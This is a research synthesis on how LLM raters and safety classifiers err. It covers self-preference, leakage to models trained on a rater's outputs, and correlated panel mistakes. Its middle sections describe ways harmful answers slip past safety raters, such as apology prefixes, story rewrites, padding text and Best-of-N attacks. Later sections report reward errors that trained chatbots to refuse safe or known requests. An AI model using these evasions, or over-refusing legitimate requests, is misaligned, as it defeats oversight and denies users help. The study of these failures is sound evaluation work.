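*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found a more uniform pattern when models ranked their own and one another's medical answers. Every rater, including those with the weakest answers, placed its own answers higher than the other raters did, by 1.22 positions on average. The two studies used different models, questions and baselines. If a rater judges by unusual standards and its own answers meet them, comparing its rankings with those of other raters will make those standards look like self-preference.

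To reduce self-preference, Yang and colleagues had raters choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority choice. Self-preference fell by an average of 31.5% in the four models that had favoured themselves most, but LongCat's fell by 69.9% and the others' by much less. Having raters explain their reasoning before choosing sometimes increased self-preference slightly.

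### Models trained on a rater's answers

A developer can avoid self-preference by choosing a rater that wrote none of the answers. But developers often train models on text from other models, so the answers may still resemble the rater's own. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether raters favour models trained on their output.

Researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained separate copies of two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each set of answers. For each pair of copies, such as the Mistral trained on GPT-4o's answers and the Mistral trained on Gemini's, the two models that wrote the training answers compared the copies' answers to 1,305 benchmark questions.

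Suppose GPT-4o gives the GPT-trained copy 60% of the wins and Gemini gives it 40%. The average is 50%, so GPT-4o's figure is 20% above average. If Gemini gives the Gemini-trained copy 60% and GPT-4o gives it 40%, Gemini's figure is also 20% above average. The leakage score is the mean of these two percentages, here 20%.

For GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6% with Mistral and 27.9% with Qwen. For Llama and Gemini, it was 16.4% and 21.9%. For GPT-4o and Llama, it was close to zero with both. Because one copy's wins are the other's losses, the score measures only how far the two raters disagree. It can't show whether both are biased or only one, and Gemini is in every pair with a large score. A score near zero could also mean that the two raters share preferences.

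The researchers then varied the relationship between the raters and the models that supplied the training answers, starting from Mistral with GPT-4o and Gemini.

| Source of the training answers | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The rater itself | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the rater's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Another model from the rater's series | 8.9% |
| A model from a different series by the same developer | 2.8% |

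The score also depended on the training method. It fell from 23.6% to 5.2% when GPT-4o and Gemini supplied only preferences between pairs of answers, not the answers themselves.

The raters could not reliably recognise text from models trained on their own answers. But the text did carry traces of its source, since a small classifier could tell with 82.4% accuracy which of the three sources a model had learned from. Rewriting the answers to remove stylistic features reduced the score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, which suggests that much of the favouritism comes from a shared style.

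Using a less closely related rater reduces this bias, as the table shows, but outsiders often don't know whose text a developer used for training. Li and colleagues also tested corrections on pairs that people had labelled, using GPT-4 as the rater. They measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly favoured models trained on its output than it wrongly favoured their opponents. Adjusting its scores with a separate set of examples reduced the gap from 17.8 points to 7.3. Changing the prompt or paraphrasing the answers did not reduce it.

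### Similar mistakes and pooled raters

Raters from different developers can still make the same mistakes. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how similar models are by comparing their answers to multiple-choice questions. Like Cohen's kappa, the measure subtracts the overlap expected by chance, which here depends on how accurate each model is. It also counts two models as more alike if they choose the same wrong option.

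Nine raters then marked free-text answers to the same questions without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models more like themselves, with correlations from 0.35 to 0.65 after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Qwen 2.5 72B marked 71% of Qwen 2.5 7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although on the multiple-choice version the smaller Qwen model was right 41% of the time and Llama 51%. One plausible reason is that raters accept wrong answers that they would also have given.

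Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. This is a correlation, and none of the models is newer than early 2025. If the trend has continued, a developer who switches to another company's rater will gain less independence than it might expect.

Pooling raters also helps less when they make similar mistakes. If three raters are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right about 90% of the time when they err independently, but only 80% when they always err on the same cases. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found that the votes in its panels were not independent and that majority voting did not reliably improve accuracy.

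Pooling can even strengthen a bias that the raters share. If three raters each independently choose a padded answer over an equally good short one 70% of the time, their majority will choose it 78% of the time. A panel that combined Llama, which is biased toward long answers, with raters biased toward short ones might do better, but the team would first have to use its own material to measure each rater's bias.

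## Tests of safety raters under changed wording, context and source

Chatbots often apologise when they refuse a dangerous request, so an apology usually indicates a safe answer. But a chatbot can also apologise and then comply, and safety raters can mistake that answer for a safe one because of the apology. Researchers test for this error as they test for the errors that order and length cause in ratings generally, by editing one feature at a time.

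### Apologies, invented sources and style

In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) had 11 raters choose the safer of two answers or declare a tie. Safety specialists wrote the prompts, which concerned misinformation, toxicity, self-harm, sexual content and child sexual abuse material. In one test, the raters compared each answer with a copy that had a single change, such as an opening apology, an invented source or a closing offer of further help. These additions leave any harmful content in place, so the right verdict is a tie. But nine raters preferred the copy with the apology, by 39 to 97 percentage points. GPT-4 Turbo had the strongest preference. Command R preferred the version without the apology by 49 points, and only Command R Plus was close to neutral.

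Comparing near-identical answers exaggerates the effect because the rater has few other differences to judge. A more realistic test compared answers from two different models and added the apology to all of one model's answers. With GPT-4 Turbo as the rater, that model's win rate rose by 15 points. The order of the answers mattered more in this test, moving the win rate by 29 points for Claude 3 Haiku. Invented sources lowered the win rate by up to 8 points, while longer wording with the same meaning changed it by no more than 2. A 15-point change would reverse many rankings, so a chatbot that apologises before giving harmful answers could appear safer than one that gives the same answers without apologising.

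Comparing the raters with people would not have revealed this weakness. The raters agreed with the human majority on 62% to 71% of pairs, and Command R Plus, which the apology affected least, tied for the lowest agreement. Some of the disagreement may come from the instructions, which encouraged the human annotators to choose the better answer when both were equally safe but told the raters to declare a tie.

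*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested four open models trained specifically to detect harmful content. A language model rewrote each of 100 answers, half of them harmful, as a bulleted list, a news report and a story. Human labels for the rewritten answers matched the original labels at least 99% of the time. The story style affected the models' ratings the most.

| Rater | Harmful answers passed, original | Harmful answers passed, as stories | Safe answers rejected, original | Safe answers rejected, as stories |
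|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |

HarmBench's rise of 24 percentage points means that it passed 12 more of the 50 harmful answers. The first three raters also rejected fewer safe stories, as if their thresholds had moved toward "safe", but they made more errors overall. Llama Guard 3 became slightly stricter, although the change amounts to only one harmful answer and three safe ones. Bulleted lists slightly improved the accuracy of all four.

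Eiras and colleagues also added harmless text around the answers, as an attacker might do to get a harmful answer past the rater. WildGuard had been the most accurate rater on the original answers, at 93%, but it now rated all 50 harmful answers safe. HarmBench rated no more of them safe than before. A developer who chose between the two by their accuracy on the original answers would have picked the one more vulnerable to this attack.

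### New facts and changed rules

A good rater ignores changes in style but responds to relevant facts and to the policy it is given. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* tested whether 13 raters do this. Most of its tests concerned users' requests, but the results for chatbot answers were similar.

To test raters on new facts, annotators wrote 194 English requests containing slang or references to events from after July 2024, around when many raters' training data ends. A short explanation of the unfamiliar term raised the raters' average F1 score by 0.06. F1 combines the share of unsafe requests that a rater catches with the share of its flags that are correct. Irrelevant explanations made little difference. The benefit disappeared on 779 requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, probably because the raters' training data already covered most of the local terms.

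The raters had more trouble with new rules. The study's basic policy allows neutral information on sensitive subjects, including resources for people who self-harm, and prohibits more harmful content. Of the policy's two variants, Variant A allows any mention of self-harm but prohibits any mention of sexual content, and Variant B prohibits any mention of a sensitive subject, even neutral information.

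Suppose a user asks where to get help with self-harm, and a chatbot gives a helpline number and suggests seeing a doctor. This answer should pass under the basic policy and fail under variant B. A school might choose variant B for a homework tutor if it wants staff to handle such questions, but the same rule would make a mental health chatbot useless. The table adds two more invented answers, the last of which counts as self-harm because the policy includes eating disorders in that category.

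| Answer | Basic policy | Variant A | Variant B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a self-harm helpline number | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Explains how contraception works | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Encourages extreme fasting | Fail | Pass | Fail |

A rater that learned the basic policy in training and applied it regardless of its instructions would always return the verdicts in the first column. It would get two of the three answers wrong under either variant.

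On the multilingual requests, the 13 raters changed about 5% of their verdicts on average under the policy variants, when they should have changed more than 15%. Removing the policy from the prompt made almost no difference to their accuracy, measured against the basic policy, so they were probably applying a boundary learned in training. A developer may want a rater to resist an instruction that declares all self-harm content safe, but the raters also had trouble with variant B, which only asks for more caution.

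The raters applied the variants better when the task did not mention safety. When the researchers asked them to sort the requests into "class 1" and "class 2" using the same rules, more than twice as many verdicts changed. Most raters also followed an absurd policy that prohibited only mentions of ball sports. The exceptions included the Claude models, which misjudged 15% to 45% of texts that were dangerous by ordinary standards but allowed under the sports policy. Neutral labels may therefore help a developer whose policy differs from the usual one, although a rater that adapts more easily may also be easier to mislead.

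Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, found a much stronger response to changes of policy. Their raters judged records of the actions of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks such as running code. The researchers made two kinds of change to the policy:

- **Equivalent rewording:** they changed the sentence structure, replaced words with synonyms or moved the exceptions to the front. Three annotators confirmed that the meaning stayed the same.
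- **A more lenient policy:** they replaced a strict policy with one that covered the same risks but tolerated more of them.

A rater may give a different verdict when it reads the same prompt again. The researchers measured how often this happened and subtracted that rate from the effect of rewording.

| Rater | Verdicts changed on an identical rerun | Further changes from equivalent rewording | Verdicts changed by the lenient policy |
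|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

Under the lenient policy, 516 verdicts changed, all but one from unsafe to safe. For every rater, the lenient policy had at least four times the effect of rewording, so the table does not support Weng and colleagues' conclusion that raters respond to meaningful and meaningless changes with "comparable strength".

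Some kinds of rewording still had a substantial effect. Moving the exceptions changed 9.1% of DeepSeek's verdicts beyond the rerun rate, and restructuring sentences changed 10.4% of Gemini's. Sensitivity also depended on the policy. GPT-5.4 mini was the least sensitive of the four smaller raters to rewording of the main policy, but the most sensitive to rewording of a different policy.

GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest rater, changed its verdicts no more often after rewording than on identical reruns, so the changes after rewording may be random variation. The study nevertheless classes it as "fragile", largely because 31% of its changed verdicts came from equivalent rewording of the policy in clear cases.

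The two studies may disagree because they changed the policy in different ways. Weng and colleagues made the same rules more or less demanding, and deliberately included many cases on which strict and lenient human labels differed. *Safety is Contextual* redefined which subjects were unsafe, which put the instructions in conflict with the raters' training. Raters may be able to apply a stricter or looser threshold to borderline cases but not a new definition of what is dangerous. Weng and colleagues' figures also show only how many verdicts changed and in which direction, so they would not reveal whether a rater changed its verdicts on the wrong cases.

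### Six criteria in six languages

A single safety verdict can combine several questions. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six general-purpose models answer six separate yes-or-no questions about each chatbot response. The questions were whether the chatbot refused, gave a safe response, gave a helpful response, explained its decision, included warnings and took account of the user's culture.

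GPT-4o mini wrote all 356 answers. Of these, 300 concerned automated decisions or advice in regulated fields such as finance, and 56 concerned violence, crime and other obvious harms. The researchers used Google Translate to produce versions in French, Arabic, Farsi, Hindi and Telugu.

The raters agreed with one another on the safety of the 300 answers about advice and decisions 74% to 79% of the time, depending on the language. Krippendorff's alpha was between −0.04 and −0.01, so they agreed no more than chance would predict. One cause was that Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of these answers unsafe, on the grounds that a chatbot should not give such advice, while the other raters mostly rated them safe.

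A simplified example shows how this produces high agreement. Suppose five raters label every answer safe and a sixth labels 75% of them unsafe. Of the 15 possible pairs of raters, ten always agree and the five that include the sixth rater agree 25% of the time, for an average of 75%. But 87.5% of all labels are "safe", so shuffling them at random would produce 78% agreement. The 75% average hides the sixth rater's fundamental disagreement with the others about whether a chatbot should give such advice.

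The raters were more consistent about obvious harms. Their agreement on safety was about 90% to 92%, with an alpha between 0.42 and 0.61. They agreed best on whether the chatbot had refused, with an alpha of about 0.9, perhaps because refusals contain clear verbal cues. Alpha was close to zero on whether the chatbot had taken account of culture.

Raw agreement was also a misleading measure of each rater's consistency with itself. When the answers about advice and decisions were reworded, GPT-4o mini gave the same safety label in 98.9% of comparisons and Claude Haiku in 84.8%, but alpha was only 0.13 for GPT-4o mini and 0.65 for Claude Haiku. GPT-4o mini, which was rating its own answers, gave nearly all of them the same label, so its verdicts could hardly change.

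A low alpha does not prove that the labels are wrong. If all the advice was safe, a rater that always answered "safe" would be right, and the study had no human labels to check this against. Some of the rewording also made the advice more confident or more cautious, which could justify a different safety label. One translation gives clearer evidence of inconsistency. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled an English answer safe but labelled its Hindi translation unsafe for lacking warnings, although the English answer lacked them too.

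### Answers obtained through attacks

Developers often test a model by trying to get past its safeguards. They report the attack success rate, which is the share of dangerous requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. A rater usually decides which answers are harmful. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, identified three ways in which these answers may differ from the ones used to validate the rater:

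- **The attack:** attacks can produce distorted text unlike ordinary harmful answers.
- **The tested model:** each model has its own style, which may be unfamiliar to the rater.
- **The subject:** some harms, such as subtle propaganda, are harder to recognise than explicit violence.

The researchers put 100 requests from the HarmBench test set to four open models using five methods, one of which was simply to make the request. A rater called StrongREJECT flagged answers that seemed harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 of the flagged answers themselves and hired people to label another 4,272. The labels recorded whether the model had complied, so an answer could count as harmful even if its instructions would not work or it gave only partial help with warnings.

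Four other raters then judged 2,746 of these answers, half of them harmful. Their average accuracy was only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing, and it varied with the model that wrote the answers. For undisguised requests, the HarmBench rater correctly judged about 45% of the answers from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of those from Gemma 3 27B.

Changing the threshold would not have helped much. JailJudge, another of the four raters, would score a harmful answer from Llama 3.1 8B above a harmless one only 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack. Random scoring would do so 50% of the time.

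The way the researchers selected the answers explains part of this result. StrongREJECT had flagged every answer in the balanced set, and half of them are harmless. A rater that always gave the same verdict as StrongREJECT would therefore be exactly 50% accurate on this set, however accurate it was on the full range of answers. So the audit measures how well other raters recognise StrongREJECT's false alarms, which is harder than telling a clear refusal from a harmful answer.

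But flagged answers determine the attack success rate, because testers usually count an attack as successful if the rater flags any of its answers to a request. One method in the study, Best-of-N, generates up to 10,000 answers per request. Even a rater that wrongly flags only one harmless answer in 1,000 would flag about ten if all 10,000 were harmless. If its errors are independent, the chance that it flags at least one, and the attack is wrongly counted as successful, is over 99.99% for each such request.

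To correct for false alarms, Schwinn and colleagues multiplied each attack success rate by the rater's precision, the share of flagged answers that people also considered harmful. For example, a reported rate of 90% would become 27% if the precision were 30%. In one comparison, the Best-of-N attack had the highest success rate before this correction and the lowest after it. A published ranking of attacks may therefore show which attack produces the most false alarms.

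The correction can also understate the danger. If an attack produces five flagged answers to the same request, and each independently has a 30% chance of being harmful, there is an 83% chance that at least one is, far above the corrected rate of 27%. The study shows that the chance of a real success rises with the number of flagged answers, and recommends collecting several for each request. Multiplying by precision also ignores harmful answers that the rater missed.

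Another proposal is to test models only on requests whose answers are easier to rate. When the researchers kept only the 41 requests on which the raters did best, average accuracy rose to 70%. Accuracy might be lower on new answers, because the researchers chose the requests using the same labels they used to measure it. A benchmark of easy cases could also leave out subtle harms.

### Overstated danger without an attack on safeguards

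Raters can raise many false alarms even when nobody is trying to bypass a model's safeguards. In *Detecting Is Not Resolving*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) gave models a growing collection of documents, some with misleading claims, and asked for recommendations on subjects such as health and finance. Small Qwen models with 3 to 14 billion parameters rated how dangerous the recommendations were.

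The raters overstated the share of dangerous answers by a factor of 2.1 to 3.7 compared with human labels. They wrongly flagged between 24% and 50% of harmless answers, and their kappa with the human labels was only 0.12 to 0.38. Training with such raters could teach a model to refuse too often. Eiras and colleagues found the opposite error with stories, where harmful answers passed as safe.

Yu and colleagues treat the reported danger rates as upper limits and rely mainly on comparisons between conditions. Human labels supported some of these comparisons. Telling Qwen 2.5 7B that it could express uncertainty reduced the share of dangerous recommendations by 48% when the smallest rater scored them, 37% when the largest did and 33% when people did. Another instruction appeared to triple the share for Mistral 7B, from 18% to 57%, but the human labels did not confirm the increase, so the rater's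 errors may have differed between the two conditions.

### Pooled safety raters

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested three panels of models that decided by majority vote. One contained the larger model from each of five families, and another the smaller model from each. For the third, they chose Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B because these models were relatively robust or had opposite biases. For example, Claude favoured the second answer and Llama the first.

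The selected panel was the least affected by irrelevant changes, but apologies and order still influenced it. Its agreement with people was 70%, compared with 71% for Llama alone. The researchers also chose the panel's members using the same tests they then used to evaluate it, so it may do worse on new material.

In Weng and colleagues' tests of equivalent policy wording, different raters changed their verdicts on mostly different cases. For any two raters, both changed their verdicts in less than 20% of the cases where at least one did. A majority vote might therefore remove many of these errors, although the study did not test this.

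The raters in Schwinn and colleagues' audit shared more of their mistakes. On several requests they were nearly unanimous but usually wrong, and their average scores did not clearly match human ratings. When three of the raters were wrong about an answer, the fourth usually was too. One rater's accuracy fell from 54% overall to 17% on such answers. The selection of answers probably contributed, since any rater similar to StrongREJECT would repeat its false alarms.

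A majority vote also cannot settle a disagreement about policy. In Vishnubhotla and colleagues' study, the other raters would usually outvote Claude Haiku and rate the financial advice as safe. A developer could reverse that result by choosing different raters for the panel.

### How accuracy can be both high and near chance

In Eiras and colleagues' study, the HarmBench rater was right on 83% of the original 100 answers and Llama Guard 3 on 92%. Schwinn and colleagues' audit also included both raters, and accuracy there was close to 50%.

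Suppose an attack produces 1,000 answers, and 900 are clear refusals that a rater correctly labels safe. The other 100 are unclear. Half of them are harmful, and the rater labels 55 of the 100 correctly. Its accuracy is 95.5% on all the answers but only 55% on the unclear ones. A validation set with many clear cases will give a figure closer to 95.5%, while an audit of flagged answers will give one closer to 55%.

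The two studies differed in other ways. Eiras and colleagues took their answers from a common test set, and some raters may have seen similar material in training. Schwinn and colleagues had raters judge answers from different models and attacks, under a labelling rule that counted partial compliance as harmful. The drop from 92% to near 50% therefore does not measure how much accuracy a rater loses because of an attack alone. The story experiment isolates a single cause better because the rewritten answers kept their meaning and nearly all their human labels.

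A safety rater's overall accuracy may be informative if the rater filters mostly ordinary conversations and the validation set resembles them. To check an attack success rate, the developer needs human labels for answers that the same attack produced from the same model. The labeled answers need to include some that the rater flagged and a sample of those it passed, because an audit of flagged answers alone cannot show how many harmful ones the rater missed.

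## Training experiments: when raters reject good answers

A rater that wrongly rejects the paracetamol answer may make a chatbot avoid other medical questions too. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) ran 814 training experiments with short factual questions to find out how far such errors spread.

The researchers trained two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to answer a question or say "I don't know". Each run used 750 training questions from one of three datasets and about 750 others for testing. The reward was 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected answer, and 0.5 for "I don't know". Depending on the run, the verdicts came from an answer key, an LLM rater, or a grader with errors that the researchers placed by hand.

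### When answering pays

The model gets a reward of 1 if the rater accepts its answer, 0 if the rater rejects it, and always 0.5 for saying "I don't know". If the rater accepts the model's answer to a question with probability a, the average reward for answering is a. Answering therefore has a higher average reward than "I don't know" only when a is above 0.5, meaning that the rater is more likely to accept the answer than to reject it.

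If the rater makes no mistakes, a is the probability that the answer is right, and the model learns to answer when its answer is more likely right than wrong. If the rater does make mistakes, a also depends on the rater's error rates, just as a model's reported pass rate does.

A rater might reject every wrong answer but accept only 40% of right ones. Even when the model is certain of an answer, the chance of acceptance is then only 0.4, so "I don't know" gets a higher reward. If the rater accepts 40% of right answers on one subject and 90% on the others, the model gets the most reward by saying "I don't know" on the first subject and answering the rest. It can do this on new questions if it can recognise the subject.

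A lenient rater causes a different problem. The main rater, Qwen3.5-9B, returned a probability that each answer was correct. When the threshold for accepting an answer was 0.5, it accepted about half of Llama's wrong answers to questions about the best-known subjects in PopQA, a dataset of factual questions. Models trained with the rater at this threshold learned to answer almost everything, so Yue and Vance raised the threshold until the rater accepted only about 35% of the untrained model's answers.

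About 83% of Llama's answers on PopQA were right, so any rater this strict had to reject more than half of the right answers, however well it could distinguish them from wrong ones. The effect on Llama depended on which right answers the rater rejected.

### The lost capitals

The strict threshold for Llama was just above 0.98. The Qwen rater gave "Rome" a 0.96 chance of being the capital of the Roman Republic, so it rejected the answer. The training set had 17 questions about the capitals of former states. Llama answered 12 correctly, and the rater rejected 11 of those.

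Yue and Vance then asked about the capitals of 270 other former states, none of which had appeared in training. Before training, Llama could name 187 of these capitals. Afterward it answered "I don't know" for 98% of those 187, including the capitals of Yugoslavia and the Ottoman Empire. It refused to answer for only about 1% of the 65 present-day countries whose capitals it could name before training. Across four strict raters, Llama refused to answer for 89% to 98% of the former capitals it could previously name, and the trained Qwen model refused for 53% to 82%.

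The raters' strictness explains part of the loss, and the rest came from which answers they rejected. To isolate the effect of strictness, the researchers graded with an answer key and rejected right answers at random, until the trained models abstained as often as those trained with the raters. Llama refused to answer 50% of the questions about former capitals, and Qwen 19%.

To test whether the verdicts on the 12 training answers were the cause, Yue and Vance copied the Qwen rater's verdicts at a more lenient threshold, where it accepted as many answers as the answer key did, and changed only those 12. Over three runs of each kind, Llama then refused an average of 5% of the former capitals in the separate test when all 12 were accepted (range 0% to 13%) and 90% when all 12 were rejected (range 79% to 100%).

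They also varied the number of rejections, starting from a stricter set of verdicts copied from a Mistral model.

| Correct training answers rejected (of 12) | Former capitals refused by Llama | Former capitals refused by Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

Rejecting four answers among 750 training questions was enough to make Llama lose most of the category. Each figure averages only two runs, and the two Llama runs with no rejections lost 9% and 54%, so small differences in the table mean little.

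The trained models could also become more extreme than their raters. A strict OLMo rater rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day ones. After training with this rater, Llama refused 89% of questions about former states and 5% of those about present-day ones. The reward helps explain this, since the rater accepted less than half of the correct answers about former states (16%) but more than half of those about present-day ones (54%).

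When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", so that Llama had to give an answer, it named the right capital for 94% of the questions it had refused. Training had mostly made Llama less likely to answer, rather than erasing what it had learned. Blocking refusals would be a poor fix for a deployed chatbot, though, because it would also force the chatbot to guess when it didn't have the answer.

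False rejections across all kinds of question did more damage. The answer key for NQ-open, another dataset, relied on text matching and rejected more than a third of the answers that a separate check counted as right. Four of the six Qwen models trained with this key answered "I don't know" to every question. When forced to answer, they were right on only 4% of new questions, compared with 26% for the untrained model.

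### Why panels and overall scores missed it

A panel of five raters, deciding by majority vote, separated right from wrong answers better than its members did individually. But at the same strictness, the panel rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers for Qwen and 10 for Llama. After training with the panel, Qwen refused to answer 85% of the questions about former capitals it had known, and Llama refused 95%.

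The panel failed because its members tended to reject the same correct answers. When one of four raters, each from a different developer, rejected a correct PopQA answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time. A more lenient panel rejected only two of the 12 answers for Qwen and four for Llama. Yue and Vance did not train a model with this panel, so panels may still help when they don't have to be so strict.

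The problem did not show up in the usual performance figures either. In the 5%-to-90% test, Llama abstained on 8% of ordinary PopQA questions when the grader accepted the 12 answers and on 6% when it rejected them, so the model trained with the rejections looked slightly more willing to answer. Its average reward, measured with the answer key on a scale from 0 to 100, was 71.4, compared with 74.1 when the grader accepted the answers. A developer could easily overlook a gap that small. The 750 test questions included only 11 former capitals that Llama had known, so losing nearly all of them barely changed the average.

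At the same rate of abstention, models withheld about as many known answers with strict raters as with random rejections (25.5 and 26.6 per 100 questions). The strict raters concentrated the refusals in particular categories, so an average over all questions could not show the loss in those categories.

Many raters had rejected correct answers not only about capitals but also to questions of the form "In what country is X?". Models trained with the raters refused 83% of new questions of this kind that Llama had reliably answered before. Models trained with random rejections refused 42%, and those trained with the answer key refused 3%.

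### Errors tied to one answer

Some rating errors barely affected new questions. When a rater rewarded a particular wrong answer, the trained model often memorised that answer but did not make similar mistakes on other questions. Yue and Vance measured this by taking wrong answers from a model trained with one rater and comparing how often that rater and the other raters accepted them. The difference was 34 percentage points on the training questions and 3 points on new ones, so only 9% of the effect carried over.

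False rejections also carry over to new questions much more when they follow a recognizable pattern. With graders designed to reject correct answers to eight visible types of question, 77% to 87% of the effect on training questions carried over to new ones, compared with about 4% when the graders rejected correct answers to a random half of the questions of every type. A model can't apply an error to new questions if nothing in them indicates where the error applies. False accepts can also spread if the rewarded answers share a feature, such as greater length, that the model can exploit.

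For the same reason, models learned little from a rater's knowledge of individual facts. Even training with the answer key or with Claude Sonnet 5.5, a much stronger model, corrected only about one more answer per 100 new questions than training without any outside knowledge. The trained models were also not much better at choosing which questions to answer than the untrained model was when it answered each question 32 times and abstained where its answers disagreed most.

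### Rewarding agreement with the model's own samples

If a rater's factual knowledge adds so little, a developer might not need the rater. Yue and Vance tested this by having the untrained model answer each training question 32 times. If at least 20 answers agreed, the most common one became the answer key. If fewer agreed, only "I don't know" earned a reward. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on errors in training rewards, lists rewards based on a model's own majority vote among those that use neither a trusted answer key nor a checker.

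Across the six combinations of two models and three datasets, self-agreement scored on average 0.2 points lower than the answer key on the 100-point scale (95% interval, 1.1 lower to 0.7 higher). After training, Qwen refused to answer for only 9% of the former capitals it had known, and Llama for 11%. The method also took little computation, since it needed 24,000 short answers before training, while a rater could have to judge 30,720 answers in every run.

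The method failed for Qwen on TriviaQA, where the reward was 3.4 points lower than with the answer key. Qwen often repeated the same wrong answer. When 20 to 25 of its 32 answers agreed, the common answer was right only 47% of the time. The grader therefore rewarded many answers that were more likely wrong than right, and Qwen learned to answer when it should have abstained.

Requiring 27 matching answers brought the reward back to the level of the answer key. But a developer needs human-labelled questions to discover that a cut-off of 20 is too low, and even 100 of them gave only a rough estimate of the right one.

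Self-agreement also can't correct a confident mistake. If a model names Sydney as Australia's capital in 25 of 32 answers, the grader will reward "Sydney" and reject "Canberra". Yue and Vance found that more knowledgeable raters still had some value. On average, Sonnet earned 2.0 points more than self-agreement, and the Qwen rater earned 3.1 points more when its prompt included the reference answer. Neither rater caused the loss of the capitals at its ordinary threshold.

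For safety ratings, the method has a more basic weakness. A model that gives the same dangerous advice 32 times agrees with itself perfectly.

### How far the result extends

All these tasks had short factual answers, and the main models had only seven or eight billion parameters. Three smaller models showed the same tendency, but more weakly. Every main run included a penalty that kept the trained model close to its original behaviour, and most settings had two to six runs. The results may therefore differ for long answers, larger models or longer training.

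Yue and Vance tried to extend the work to refusals of dangerous requests. Two untrained models answered 1,200 harmless and 500 harmful requests from ten categories, and two raters scored the answers. But the raters did not concentrate their rejections of harmless answers in particular categories, so the task could not test whether such a pattern would spread, and the researchers trained no model on it. The attempt provides no evidence about whether the effect occurs in safety training.

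Other experiments show that false rejections do not always lead to refusals. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) used a checker that rejected every answer in English, including correct ones. A Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, while an OLMo model inserted repetitive English words that caused errors in the language detector. Both models then improved at the task after a delay. According to the study, if a checker rejects every answer in a domain, training in that domain can at best plateau.

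The outcomes probably differ because the second study gave no reward for declining to answer. In Yue and Vance's training method, the model gives eight replies to a question, and the update favours those with above-average rewards. If the rater rejects all eight, they all earn 0 and the update favours none of them. But if one reply is "I don't know" and the rater rejects the other seven, that reply earns 0.5 and the update favours it. If refusing earns more than answering, false rejections therefore teach the model to refuse.

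Developers can try to reduce false rejections directly. *TinyV* (2025) found that rule-based checkers often reject correct answers because of how they are worded. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) uses a small language model to recheck answers that a rule-based checker has rejected. This could recover a correct answer in an unusual format. It would probably have helped less with the former capitals, because the second rater might have rejected the same answers as the first.

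### Rule-based rewards

Safety training usually rewards some refusals, so false rejections could have the same effect there. The most direct evidence comes from an OpenAI study, *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024). The researchers first trained a chatbot with human ratings of answers to safety-related requests. Their content policy separated requests that the chatbot should refuse from safe ones on similar subjects, such as a request to classify a harmful text.

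The first chatbot refused every safe request in the evaluation and had a perfect safety score. The researchers traced the refusals to the data behind the reward model. Only a third of the safe requests came with a badly rated refusal, and the data contained three times as many well-rated refusals as badly rated ones. The resulting reward model gave unnecessary refusals almost the same score as helpful answers.

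The team then added an unnecessary refusal, marked as a poor answer, to the comparisons for every safe request. The next chatbot no longer refused everything. This is good evidence that the reward model's errors caused the refusals, since adding to its data reduced them. But the human labels may all have been correct, because the problem was a lack of bad refusals to compare with good answers.

Mu and colleagues also replaced the human safety ratings with rules. A language model estimated the probability that each of several simple statements was true of an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "expresses an inability to comply". The researchers multiplied each probability by a weight and added the results to the ordinary reward for helpfulness. They fitted the weights so that the total reward ranked answers as the written policy required.

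Human evaluators who knew the policy compared the resulting chatbots:

| Safety reward | Replies without disallowed content | Safe requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None, helpfulness only | 93.6% | 1.9% |
| Corrected human ratings | 100% | 15.3% |
| Rules | 97.3% | 3.0% |

For example, the chatbot trained on human ratings refused to discuss how to steal a base in baseball. The chatbot trained with the rules refused far fewer such requests but let through some disallowed content. The two chatbots also learned from different example answers, so this comparison alone doesn't show that errors in the human ratings caused the extra refusals. In another test, the researchers kept the human examples and the human reward model but added the rules to the reward. Refusals of safe requests fell by 16 percentage points, so the original reward was at least partly responsible.

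The most informative experiment varied only the size of the language model that checked the statements. The table shows how often a worse answer received a higher total reward than the ideal one.

| Size of rater | Errors on safe requests | Errors on requests to refuse outright |
|---|---|---|
| Extra small | 32.7% | 5.2% |
| Small | 17.3% | 0.9% |
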